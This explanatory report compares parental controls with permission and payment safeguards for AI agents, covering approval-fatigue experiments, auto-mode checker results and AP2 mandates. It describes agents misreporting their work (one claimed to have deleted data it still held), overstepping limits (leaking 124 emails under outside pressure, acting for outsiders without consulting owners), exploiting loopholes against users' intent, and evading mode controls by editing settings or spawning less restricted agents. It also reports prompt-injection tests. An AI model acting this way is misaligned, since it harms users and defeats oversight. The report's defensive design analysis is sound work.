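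Auto mode was optional at launch and later became the usual starting mode. Developers choose the mode and can switch during a session with a keyboard shortcut, but a company's administrator can remove auto mode from their choices. In the desktop version, auto mode was off at launch until an administrator turned it on for the organization.

The agent should not be able to choose its own mode. Joshi lists several ways it could get around this, such as editing the file that stores the setting or scheduling a second agent with fewer restrictions.

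Joshi also found that every tested harness that had a mode for skipping all approvals turned off the sandbox in that mode. One click therefore removed both protections, and an agent following a hidden instruction could use everything on the computer that the user could. A safer design would skip the approval requests but keep the sandbox and the strictest refusals.

### Predicting what a user would allow

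An agent that books travel or prepares a tax return may need dozens of pieces of personal data. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues propose software that learns from a user's past answers to permission requests and then answers new requests for the user.

Researchers recruited 205 US adults online and excluded two for invalid responses. Participants imagined training a personal assistant and answered 20 questions about which data it could share with tools such as a travel-booking service. They could choose to share always, share this time, refuse this time or refuse always. Five of the questions included data that the task didn't need, and the researchers warned participants that this could happen.

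Several factors affected the answers:

- **The subject.** Participants chose "always share" for 55.6% of entertainment data but only 22.2% of financial data.
- **The sensitivity of the data.** They withheld Social Security numbers in about 46% of the cases where the task needed one.
- **Their own concerns.** Across all participants, the "always share" figure for travel data was 36.0%. Among those who named travel as a privacy concern, it was 20.3%.
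- **Age and experience.** Older participants chose "always share" less often, and people who used AI more tended to share more.
- **The agent's mistakes.** The share of participants who never chose "always share" was 17.2% when the agent asked only for necessary data and 25.6% when it also asked for unnecessary data. Fewer questions were of the second kind, however, so participants also had fewer chances to choose it.

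Wu and colleagues then built a prediction system from two parts. A statistical method finds participants with similar answers. An AI model, OpenAI's o3-mini, combines its suggestions with the user's own past decisions, age, education and attitudes to privacy. The researchers tested the system on questions it hadn't seen:

| Past questions available for each user | Share of decisions predicted correctly |
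|---|---|
| None | 66.9% |
| 1–4 | 77.7% |
| 4–16 | 85.1% |

Participants had agreed to share in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the data, so a program that shared everything would have been right 69.3% of the time. The system did slightly worse than that when it had no past answers to learn from, but a few answers improved its accuracy a lot.

The system was 85.1% accurate. In 1,000 decisions with the same mix of answers, it would share data against the user's wishes about 47 times and withhold data the user was happy to share about 103 times. Accuracy rose to 94.4% on its most confident predictions, but these covered only 25.9% of the decisions, so the user would have to make the rest.

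The system did especially badly on payment details, with 59.1% accuracy. It refused 87.5% of the payment-detail requests that participants had allowed. These errors protect the user's money, but they would often stop a shopping agent from buying anything.

Accuracy also varied between participants, averaging 97.6% for the most predictable fifth and 69.7% for the least predictable fifth. For one participant, who shared freely in some areas of life and refused in others, the system was right 49.0% of the time.

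The larger problem is that Wu and colleagues trained and tested the system only on "always" and "never" answers. In about 55% of decisions about data the task needed, participants asked the assistant to check with them next time. If the system decided those cases itself, it would override the only clear instruction these users had given. The accuracy figures don't measure how well it would decide such cases, because the researchers excluded them.

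Software can predict a user's choice accurately and still make a bad decision. When participants mistakenly believed that a task needed certain data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. Software that predicted their choices perfectly would share it too, and the user would lose the chance to notice the mistake. Wu and colleagues recognize some of these risks. They recommend asking the user when the prediction is uncertain and letting users revoke permissions. Their participants were answering questions about an imaginary assistant, and may be more careful with one that holds their real bank details.

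### How agents get money

If a user gives an agent only a card number, a shop cannot tell what the user agreed to buy. Several groups are therefore designing mandates, digitally signed statements of what an agent may buy.

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent system records who authorized the agent, what instructions they gave and what the agent bought. EMVCo, which manages the specifications for chip cards, has released a draft framework for card payments by agents for comment. The framework would let the companies involved in a card payment see what the consumer authorized, information they don't routinely exchange today, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

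The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open specification that Google announced in September 2025. Its developers have since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes standards for secure sign-in. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), the alliance's head, Andrew Shikiar, calls for standards that his organization would help write, arguing that purchases by agents need proof of a person's authorization and limits. AP2 was still in "early pilots" in July 2026, according to Lumar's *AP2*, a guide to preparing websites for agents.

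Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, each purchase needs two mandates. The checkout mandate covers the goods, and the shop checks it. The payment mandate covers the money, and the payment companies check it. To let the agent buy something later without asking again, the user first signs "open" versions that contain only limits. The agent then produces "closed" versions for one order.

The limits can include:

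- which shops the agent may use
- which items it may buy, and how many
- the smallest and largest amount for a payment
- a total budget for repeated payments
- how often it may pay, for example once a month and at most 12 times
- when the permission expires

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes an example order for a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers in women's size 9, at $199. Suppose the user wants the agent to buy them when they go on sale and sets a maximum of $200. The purchase goes as follows:

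1. The shopping agent drafts the open mandates, naming the shoes, the shop and the maximum price.
2. A separate screen shows these limits to the user, who confirms them, for example with a fingerprint. The software behind the screen signs the mandates, and the user can leave. AP2 doesn't allow an AI model to run this screen.
3. When the shoes go on sale, the agent puts together an order. The shop signs it, which fixes the contents and the price.
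4. The agent fills in the closed mandates for this order and signs them with its own digital key. The open mandates name that key, so another agent can't use them.
5. The company that holds the user's card details checks the order against the payment limits. It then issues a payment token, a temporary substitute for the card number that covers only this order.
6. The shop checks that the order contains the right shoes and that the user allowed purchases from this shop. It then passes the token on for payment.
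7. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order and takes the payment. The processor and the shop each send back a signed receipt.

If the shop had charged $210, the company holding the card details would have refused at step 5. The shop can also send the order back for the user to approve directly, for instance if it isn't sure which item the user wanted. In AP2's example, the open checkout mandate expires after an hour. A user waiting weeks for a sale would need one that lasts longer, although AP2 recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish.

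AP2 applies the same principle that Joshi applies to commands. Because the shopping agent runs on an AI model, AP2 treats it as a possible attacker and requires ordinary program code to do all the checking.

However, the agent still drafts the mandates. If it wrote the men's size 9 and the user confirmed without noticing, the order would pass every later check. The signature proves that the user approved the text on the screen, which may differ from what the user meant.

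AP2 also has a weakness in how it prevents repeat purchases. It forbids an agent to use an open mandate for a second order unless the first was rejected, because otherwise the agent could buy the shoes twice. But this rule is addressed to the agent, the one participant that AP2 treats as untrusted. To enforce it reliably, the shop or the payment companies would have to track which mandates the agent had already used. They would also need such a record to enforce a total budget.

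If the user disputes a purchase, the mandates and receipts together show what the user approved and what the shop sold. AP2 leaves the dispute process to others, so the records can show that the user signed for the wrong size, but not who pays to return the shoes.

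## Experiments and usage records on approval fatigue

Researchers were testing how carefully people read security prompts years before AI agents existed.

Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2014), in *Harder to Ignore?*, asked online workers to click "Yes" on a series of pop-up dialogs. After 1, 3 or 20 of them, the text changed and told the workers to click "No," which would let them finish early. Anyone who read the new text had a good reason to follow it. Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, repeated the experiment with the original software:

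| Ordinary dialogs before the change | Clicked "No," 2014 | Clicked "No," 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 of 106 (47%) | 28 of 99 (28%) |
| 3 | 43 of 107 (40%) | 23 of 104 (22%) |
| 20 | 24 of 114 (21%) | 14 of 94 (15%) |

Both times, workers who had seen 20 dialogs were about half as likely to notice the change as those who had seen one. Making workers move the cursor across the message before "Yes" would work helped them notice. With this requirement, 55% in 2014 and 37% in 2019 noticed the change after 20 dialogs.

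These workers had little to lose by clicking carelessly, so Busse and colleagues ran a second experiment with a bonus. Participants earned up to 50 cents for correct clicks but lost the whole bonus if they accepted a message from an unknown sender. The bonus cut the share of wrong clicks by 12 to 14 percentage points.

Phone permissions have similar problems. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Let the Agent Do It?* that studies of Android found that users paid limited attention to permission requests and often did not understand them.

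### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's August 2026 experiment used a similar method. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission prompts. The research vendor had changed only the text on the screen, so approving the command did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the vendor was measuring.

The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%). Auto mode's automatic checker blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that the checker blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked 6 that the checker allowed. The other numbers in this table follow from those four:

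| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the checker could have stopped a command, they would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%. Adding a person to the checker raises the share blocked by only 0.6 percentage points.

Testers caught 15% of the commands that the checker blocked but only 5% of those it missed. The commands that the checker missed were probably harder for people to recognize too. A second reviewer is most useful when it catches what the first one misses, and these testers rarely did.

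It also matters who has the final say. If users could overrule the checker and approved the same commands as the testers did, only the 137 commands (13.0%) that both the checker and the testers had blocked would stay blocked. A warning that the checker had objected would probably make people more careful, but the experiment didn't test that. Auto mode returns to manual approvals after repeated blocks, so a person may get the final say in the sessions that most need a careful decision.

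### How much of the failure was fatigue

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline looks like approval fatigue, but they were already approving about 83% of dangerous commands near the start. If they had kept blocking 17%, they would have blocked about 179 commands instead of 143.

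Most of the failure must therefore have other causes. Some testers may have picked up a habit of clicking "approve" in earlier work, and others may not have understood the command. Anthropic describes them as professional testers, but they may not all have been experienced programmers, and its announcement doesn't include the commands.

The decline may be partly due to who was in each group. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers saw the command early or late, or whether the vendor randomized the timing. Testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the late group may have included more people who were careless from the start. The pop-up experiments avoided this problem by fixing the number of dialogs for each group in advance.

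Two rates also show little about the shape of the decline. Attention might collapse after 10 prompts or fade slowly over 50, and a designer would need to know which. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires as requests pile up, but its curve is simulated, and the paper calls for a study of real reviewers to replace it.

The testers faced no consequences for mistakes, and the bonus experiment suggests that this affects performance. If real consequences improved the testers' results by as much as the bonus did, they would have blocked about 27% of the commands, still far below 89%. This is only a rough estimate, because a developer who might delete a company's database has much more to lose than 50 cents.

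Anthropic also had an interest in the result. Small flaws in the design can't explain such a large gap between people and the checker, but another group should repeat the experiment with developers working on their own code. None of this evidence shows how parents behave when a law such as Texas's makes them approve every download.

### What approval rates show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's usage records. An earlier Anthropic engineering post put the figure at 93%. Neither figure proves that users have stopped reading the prompts, as a simple calculation shows.

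Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are bad. A perfect reviewer would refuse those 10 and approve the other 99%. Claude Code users approve 97%, so they would refuse 30 requests, which might include all 10 bad ones or none of them. If users caught bad requests at the testers' rate of 13.6%, they would approve about nine of the 10, and their overall approval rate could still be 97%. To measure attention, researchers have to know which requests are bad, and the simplest way to know is to plant one.

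Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval and 3% of individual prompts, so they don't approve everything. The higher rate for plans doesn't prove that people read them more carefully. A plan describes a whole piece of work, and a user may reject it because they would prefer another approach, whereas they have less reason to have a preference about a routine command.

Many users also avoid the prompts. About 25% of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips permissions, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule allowing some shell commands.

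Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow programs such as Python to run whatever code the agent writes, which has almost the same effect. It is unclear whether these percentages cover all users or only those with rules. If they cover all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule gave the agent almost unlimited freedom. If they cover only users with rules, about a quarter of all users did. Anthropic says the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

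These users see fewer prompts, so they count less in the 97% approval rate, or not at all. The most impatient people may therefore affect it least. The figures also date from before auto mode became the usual starting mode, and auto mode suspends the broadest rules while it is on.

Skipping approvals can cause damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the command's effect clear, with some cases in both groups. Failure reports alone can't show how often automatic approval goes wrong, but these do show that some users would not have known what they were approving even if they had read the prompt.

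### Experiments and surveys by other researchers

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who didn't work in software supervise an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions involving email, travel and shopping. The day's tasks required 11 of them. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages without being asked.

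One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. They blocked 59.7% of the overreach, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and people saw only 18 of them. More than a third of the actions were overreach, so participants had more reason to stay alert than a programmer who might see one bad command in a hundred.

Some of the approvals were probably deliberate. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task didn't require it, but a participant might have welcomed one of the seven actions, a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Of the 34 people, 30 allowed it. Excluding that call, the group approved 32% of the overreach.

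In a second group of 44 people, a model allowed eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. These participants had fewer prompts to answer, and most of the prompts deserved a refusal, yet they approved 46.1% of the overreach cases. Reducing the number of prompts therefore didn't improve people's decisions. But the study took about 11 minutes, too short to show how much someone who answers prompts all day would benefit from getting fewer.

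The remaining 35 people first set a rule ("allow," "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions during the day. The share of overreach they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among the people who had to answer every prompt.

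In 133 of 148 cases, overreach in this group went ahead because participants approved it when asked. Yan could not establish why they were so permissive. Writing the rules may have made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but the study didn't test this. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control. They had no real money or messages at stake. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after the initial random assignment, although the result was similar without them.

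Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 developers who use agents at work, one of whom complained about permission requests that "every 10 seconds I have to click something." The researchers then surveyed a larger group, of whom 107 answered questions about these requests. Of those, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. About a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time.

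Fatigue explains only part of this. Some developers pay less attention when the agent works in a sandbox, where a mistake can do less damage, and 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain more privileges. Skimming harmless requests and stopping to check a deletion is a good use of time. But these are self-reports, and Anthropic's testers missed most of the commands that should have made them stop.

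People can also be confident and wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise a coding agent that sometimes produced a hidden defect that passed the basic checks. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the other 43 (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. This suggests that asking reviewers how sure they are is a poor way to check their work, though the study didn't measure approval fatigue, since participants were reviewing finished code.

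Dissanayake and colleagues also gave participants tasks in which the agent failed visibly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task immediately after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. These numbers are very small, but if the pattern holds in larger studies, a warning or a bad experience will keep people alert only briefly.

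*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's output during ordinary work to see whether the reviewer catches them. This would identify a tired reviewer sooner than waiting for a real accident, but it would also give the reviewer more to check.

### The checker makes mistakes too

The checker is an AI model that compares an action with what the user asked for. Every planted command in the August experiment was dangerous, so a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic had measured wrongful blocks in an earlier test on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents. The checker blocked 0.4% of them, or about 40.

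In the same round of tests, the checker missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic found that in the cases it missed, the checker usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic said that switching to the checker might be a step backward for people who already reviewed every action carefully.

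The checker does much worse when the user's instructions are vague. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes an outside test of an early version on deliberately ambiguous tasks. The checker let through 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones (20%). The test was designed to be difficult, so 81% isn't the miss rate in normal use. But the 89% from Anthropic's experiment applies only to clearly dangerous commands, and much of what worries users is less clearly dangerous.

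Anthropic also paid for tests against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety testing company, tried synthetic attacks on the checker, whose miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Another company, Trajectory Labs, hid harmful instructions in material that agents would read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against those models with permissions skipped, so there were very few attacks left for the checker to stop.

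The day after the August announcement, the programmer Simon Willison accepted on his blog that an automatic checker is better than constant approval requests. But he pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wanted independent confirmation of the claims about hidden instructions. He preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

### Serious harm in real sessions

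Anthropic also compared real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions for review, and all came from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model scored each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a company's live database.

Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found a gap in the same direction at every level of severity it tested. The evidence is useful because it comes from real work, but users chose their own modes. Developers working on live systems may have preferred manual approval because a mistake there would do serious damage, in which case their sessions would contain serious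 harm more often even if both modes were equally safe.

The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, and the safety systems may have flagged a larger share of sessions in one mode than in the other. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 72 |
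| Share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Share of all sessions | 0.063% | 0.072% |

In this invented example, auto mode looks much safer among the flagged sessions but is slightly more dangerous overall. Anthropic's announcement doesn't include the numbers of flagged and unflagged sessions needed to rule this out. Anthropic could get a more reliable answer by randomly choosing which consenting users start in each mode and counting serious harm across all their sessions, including those of users who later switch.

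## Which design features transfer from children to software agents

The case for borrowing parental controls for AI agents is an argument from analogy:

1. A child and an agent both act on authority that someone else granted.
2. Both can go beyond that authority.
3. Neither a parent nor an agent's user has enough attention to check everything.
4. Controls that work for children should therefore work for agents.

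The premises are broadly true, but they don't establish the conclusion.

### How well the premises hold

Children and software agents both act on authority that someone grants them, but several companies also shape what an agent does. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues) lists the company that trains the model, the one that runs it and the developer of the program around it. The paper cites a test of 23 AI models in which most of the models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. A shopping agent could therefore stay within every limit its user set and still favor the seller.

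Children and software agents can also both exceed their authority. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the law professor Tamar Frankel's observation that people delegate power for a narrower purpose than it could serve. A child given a card to buy lunch can also use it to buy game currency, and an agent that can tidy a folder can usually delete it. Agents have exceeded their limits both in tests and in ordinary use.

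The legal scholar Kolt (2026) argues that human agents tend to cause harm through disloyalty, while AI agents often cause it because they lack the competence for an unfamiliar task. A penalty that may deter a tempted teenager therefore won't correct an AI agent's incompetence.

Parents and users of software agents both have limited attention for reviewing requests. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so it is risky to rely on users to read every request. No comparable experiment has measured how carefully parents read the requests they receive.

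Applying parental control features to software agents assumes that the controls work for children, and for reasons that also apply to agents. Research hasn't shown that parental controls generally leave children better off, but some mechanisms clearly do what they are designed to do. A card company can decline a purchase that exceeds a limit whoever attempts it, so the same limit should work on an agent. A control that depends on a child's fear of getting into trouble, or on the child growing up, probably won't work on an agent.

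### Loopholes in children and AI models

A mother tells her son not to jump on "that couch," so he jumps on the other one. He understood what she meant but used a loophole, acting on another possible reading of her words. The psychologists Sophie Bridgers, Tomer Ullman and colleagues surveyed 260 US parents about this behavior, and many gave examples, according to Scientific American's *Let Kids Be ‘Little Lawyers’*. *Learning Loopholes*, which reports four studies with 733 participants, found that the behavior emerges at around age five or six. Children expected a loophole to get them into less trouble than refusing.

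Murthy, Bridgers and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior*, gave children and AI models the same 12 scenarios. In one task, 78 children rated how much trouble a character would get into for obeying, refusing or using a loophole. The children expected loopholes to bring more trouble than obeying but less than refusing, and several of the larger models gave similar ratings.

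In the other task, 60 children aged five to nine had to invent loopholes. They succeeded in 159 of 357 answers (45%), and older children did better. No model matched the eight- and nine-year-olds. The models often had the character hide something or pretend to obey, which didn't count as a loophole.

Newer models did better. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to keep as many objects as possible but also to comply with a user, who then asked for "some." Meta's Llama 3.1 70B gave away only one object in 318 of 480 trials (66%), although it correctly answered that the user wanted more than one when the researchers asked it separately.

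Neither the number of objects nor their price changed this behavior. The model gave away one object even when it had 10,000. In a further set of stories, whether a request came from a boss, an equal or a subordinate had no consistent effect on the model, although people's willingness to use a loophole does depend on who is asking.

The researchers created the conflict by giving the models a goal that clashed with the user's, and several models gave away more than one object anyway. All the models are also old now, so the 66% figure is weak evidence about current agents. But the experiment shows that a model can identify what a user wants and still act on a different reading.

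Users should therefore put important limits in a form that software can check, such as a $500 cap instead of "Don't spend too much," which is open to interpretation. Exact rules can still have gaps. In another scenario Murthy and colleagues used, a father says "No more computer tonight," and his son switches to a tablet. A limit on total screen time would cover both devices, just as a cap on total spending covers every shop.

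### How agents differ from children

**Speed and number of requests.** Kolt expects monitoring to be costly when agents work faster and on a larger scale than people can. According to Wu and colleagues, the two usual kinds of phone permission don't suit agents. Asking when the user installs an app depends on knowing the app's needs in advance, but an agent works out what it needs during the task. Asking at the moment of use suits an app that needs only a few things, such as the phone's location, but an agent may need many pieces of data for one task.

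A child can be in only one shop at a time, but a user can run ten copies of an agent at once, and some agents can start helpers of their own. If each copy has its own limit, the ten together can use ten times that amount.

Strangers can manipulate both children and agents. A child who reads "delete all your files" on a web page will probably ignore it, but an agent may treat the text as an instruction because it has no reliable way to tell its user's words from anyone else's. Cheong and colleagues describe agents that disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal data after an outsider made the request sound urgent. Another agent recognized that it should consult its owner about an outsider's request, then complied without doing so.

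Age is a rough guide to a child's maturity, but software agents have no equivalent. Neither an agent's age nor its general ability is a good guide to its reliability. Cheong and colleagues cite a test of 14 leading agents which found that reliability had not improved as much as accuracy over 18 months. An agent could complete a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

**An agent's track record may expire.** A 15-year-old who has handled money sensibly for a year will be the same person next month, but an agent may be running on a new model under the same product name. Its track record would then describe the old model. The new model could be better on average but worse at the tasks a particular user cares about.

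Software agents have no money, reputation or freedom at stake, so punishment doesn't deter them. Kolt warns that giving them such stakes could backfire, because an agent that valued its own money would have a conflict of interest with its user.

### Privacy and growing independence

Parents have to weigh a child's interests against safety. Driscoll and colleagues cite research suggesting that heavy reliance on restrictions can keep children from learning to regulate their own behavior, leaving them less prepared for online risks as they get older. They also cite concerns about whether monitoring tools adequately protect children's privacy. A parent may therefore have good reason to loosen a limit or leave a teenager's messages unread, even if closer control would be safer that day.

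A user has practical reasons to loosen an agent's limits, mainly to save time. Whether a user could also owe an agent privacy or independence is an open question. Choi and colleagues don't consider models to be moral agents, and they take no position on whether models truly have beliefs about what people intend. Cheong and colleagues say that agents have nothing at stake, but that point is about legal deterrence and doesn't settle whether users owe agents anything.

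For now, a complete record of an agent's actions is easier to justify than a complete record of a teenager's messages. But an agent's record may contain other people's emails, and those people do have a claim to privacy.

### Nine features compared

| Feature | For a child | For an agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal on silence | A game doesn't download until a parent approves | An action doesn't run until the user approves | Transfers |
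| Cap that spares small requests | Small purchases go through up to a total | The same, with one total for the agent and all its copies | Transfers with changes |
| Single-purpose approval | One approval covers one item | One approval covers one exact command or payment | Transfers |
| Renewed consent | A parent approves again after an app changes | A user approves again after a tool or the model changes | Transfers with changes |
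| Revocable exception | A parent can block an allowed app again | Withdrawal also stops helpers and work in progress | Transfers with changes |
| Notice when supervision ends | A parent learns that a teenager has left supervision | A user learns that someone has turned off a check, and the agent pauses | Transfers with changes |
| Enforcement outside the delegate's reach | Changing a setting takes a parent's password | Separate software holds the rules and counts the spending | Transfers |
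| Tiers | Permissions depend on age | Agents have no equivalent of age | Does not transfer |
| Monitoring | Activity reports, limited by the child's privacy | Complete records with automatic alerts | Transfers with changes |

### Approvals and caps

A supervisor who hasn't seen a request hasn't agreed to it, whether it comes from a child or a software agent. The rule that silence means refusal therefore transfers to agents, although the timing should differ. An Ask to Buy request can reasonably wait a day for a parent, but an agent working overnight needs an immediate refusal.

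The harness also has to determine whether anyone is there to answer. Joshi warns against treating a whole conversation as supervised because the user typed one message, since an automatic message that arrives hours later could then start work with the absent user's authority. Joshi recommends deciding whether the agent is supervised each time it starts work.

Caps that let small requests through need more changes to work for software agents. *Provable Authority* (2026), a proposed protocol, gives the example of a company whose agent can pay routine invoices. The agent can pay an established supplier $3,800, but a person must approve a $50,000 payment to a new one.

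Many small payments are harder to keep track of. *SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between agents, warns that each payment can be valid while the total exceeds what the user intended, for example if an agent splits a large purchase into small ones. Under *AIP* (2026), another proposed protocol, each authorization has its own ceiling, and other software has to track the total. Without that software, ten helpers with a limit of 50 cents each could spend $5 between them, or more if any paid twice.

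*AESP* (2026) proposes setting aside each helper's limit from the main agent's remaining budget. If the main agent has $100 and assigns $60 to one helper, it can assign at most $40 to another. Each payment a helper makes also reduces the main agent's budget.

Single-purpose approvals transfer well because they don't depend on the delegate's age, motives or skill. The cases over authorization windows showed how much a child could spend when one password covered more than one purchase. In *Provable Authority*, a person's approval of the $50,000 payment doesn't raise the agent's limit for the next one. Joshi applies the same principle to commands that run outside the sandbox. A standing permission covers only the exact command, so changing one character triggers a new request. Strict approvals mean more requests, so they make most sense for actions that are expensive or hard to undo.

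### Changes, withdrawals and notices

Renewing consent matters at least as much for agents as for children's apps. *SoK* points out that once a user grants standing permission, nobody reconsiders the purpose or combined effect of later payments. Joshi describes a related failure, in which an outside tool changes the command it runs but keeps its old approval.

Software can detect such changes by storing a digital fingerprint of the approved file and requesting approval again if the fingerprint no longer matches. Unlike Google Play's system, this doesn't rely on developers to report changes. But even correcting a spelling mistake changes the fingerprint, which could produce many pointless requests. Fingerprinting a settings file also doesn't detect changes to the separate scripts that the file launches.

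Switching an agent to a new model changes the delegate itself, and nothing closely comparable happens with a child. A request to "approve the new model" would give most users little information to base a decision on. It would be more useful to suspend the agent's broadest permissions until the new model has completed some of the user's ordinary tasks under closer supervision.

Parents can withdraw an exception for one app by blocking it. When an agent's permission is withdrawn, any helpers it has started must also stop. Joshi's own harness passed a test of this, but Joshi warns that a command that a helper has already started can keep running.

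Taking back data is even harder. Cheong and colleagues describe an agent that told a researcher it had deleted certain names that were still in its current session. Users should therefore check what the system has deleted rather than rely on the agent's statement.

In families, notices inform the parent and may also deter the child. Only the first benefit transfers to software agents, because an agent has nothing to lose.

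A teenager may be entitled to end supervision, but an agent should never be able to. Notices about agents should therefore cover changes that people make, such as a coworker turning off the sandbox, and the agent should pause until its user responds. This is a reasonable extension of the notices used in parental controls, but there is no good evidence yet of how users would react.

### Enforcement, tiers and monitoring

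Controls that the delegate can't alter may work better for software agents than for children. A child can borrow a friend's tablet, and some parents need their child's help with the device they are trying to control. An agent in a sandbox has no other device to use unless it escapes the sandbox.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes six ceilings, including one on computing costs and one on actions that can't be undone. Software separate from the agent sets these limits at the start and tracks usage against them. The agent can't renegotiate them, and they can only shrink as it passes work to other agents. In an article on agency law, Desai (2026) argues more broadly that good software engineering can address several of the dangers of AI agents, and that its methods are arguably stronger than the law's ways of disciplining human agents.

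These are arguments about design, and building such a system is difficult. Joshi's harness, for example, failed a check of whether it hid login details from all of the agent's tools.

Age tiers don't transfer to software agents. Track records are an imperfect substitute, because an update can make them out of date and a good record on $10 purchases is weak evidence of how an agent would handle a $5,000 one. Users can still sort tasks by how much damage a mistake could do. An agent could search freely, make small purchases up to a cap and ask before doing anything irreversible. These limits depend on the task, so they still apply as the agent improves.

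Monitoring carries over from children to software agents with two changes. The record has to come from the harness, the software that runs the model, because a model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong even when it sounds plausible. The system also has to pick out what the user should see, since having to read everything would take away the benefit of using an agent.

Other AI agents could do some of this checking. Kolt considers that promising but potentially dangerous, because the monitors share the weaknesses of the agents they check. Monitoring only identifies problems, so it can't replace limits meant to prevent them.

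### Booking a trip for $500

Google introduced its Agent Payments Protocol with the example of a user who wants a flight and hotel in Palm Springs for at most $700, according to Facephi's *Agentic Payments in Travel*. Suppose a user has $500 for a similar trip within the United States.

In the simplest design, the user has to approve every step the agent takes, such as searching for flights, opening hotel pages or comparing prices. By the time a payment comes up, the user has approved about 30 harmless requests. The $500 budget is only an instruction to the agent, so the user also has to add up the prices.

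In a better design, the user sets these limits at the start:

- The total is $500, including anything the agent's helpers spend. Separate payment software keeps count.
- The agent can buy items costing up to $25 without asking, but anything above that needs its own approval.
- The airline and hotel can receive the traveler's name and date of birth, but not a passport number. Wu and colleagues note that a faulty or malicious booking tool might ask for one even on a domestic flight.
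- The permission ends on Friday evening, and the user can cancel it sooner.

The booking might then go as follows:

1. The agent searches without asking and finds a flight for $260. The user approves it.
2. The price rises to $285 before the agent pays. The approval no longer matches, so the user gets a new request and approves that too.
3. The agent finds a hotel for $190, but the user is asleep and doesn't answer. The agent can't book it, and the room is gone by morning. The user approves another for $195, which brings the total to $480.
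4. The agent pays $15 for a seat without asking, for a total of $495.
5. The agent tries to add a $20 bag. The price is below $25, but the total would reach $515, so the payment software blocks it and asks the user.

If the user approves the bag, that approval covers only the bag and doesn't give the agent another $20 to spend on something else.

| Action | Requests if every step needs approval | Requests in the better design |
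|---|---|---|
| Setting the limits | 0 | 1 |
| 30 searches and page visits | 30 | 0 |
| Giving personal details to the airline and hotel | 2 | 0 |
| Flight, including the price change | 2 | 2 |
| Hotel, including the unanswered request | 2 | 2 |
| Seat | 1 | 0 |
| Bag | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 38 | 6 |

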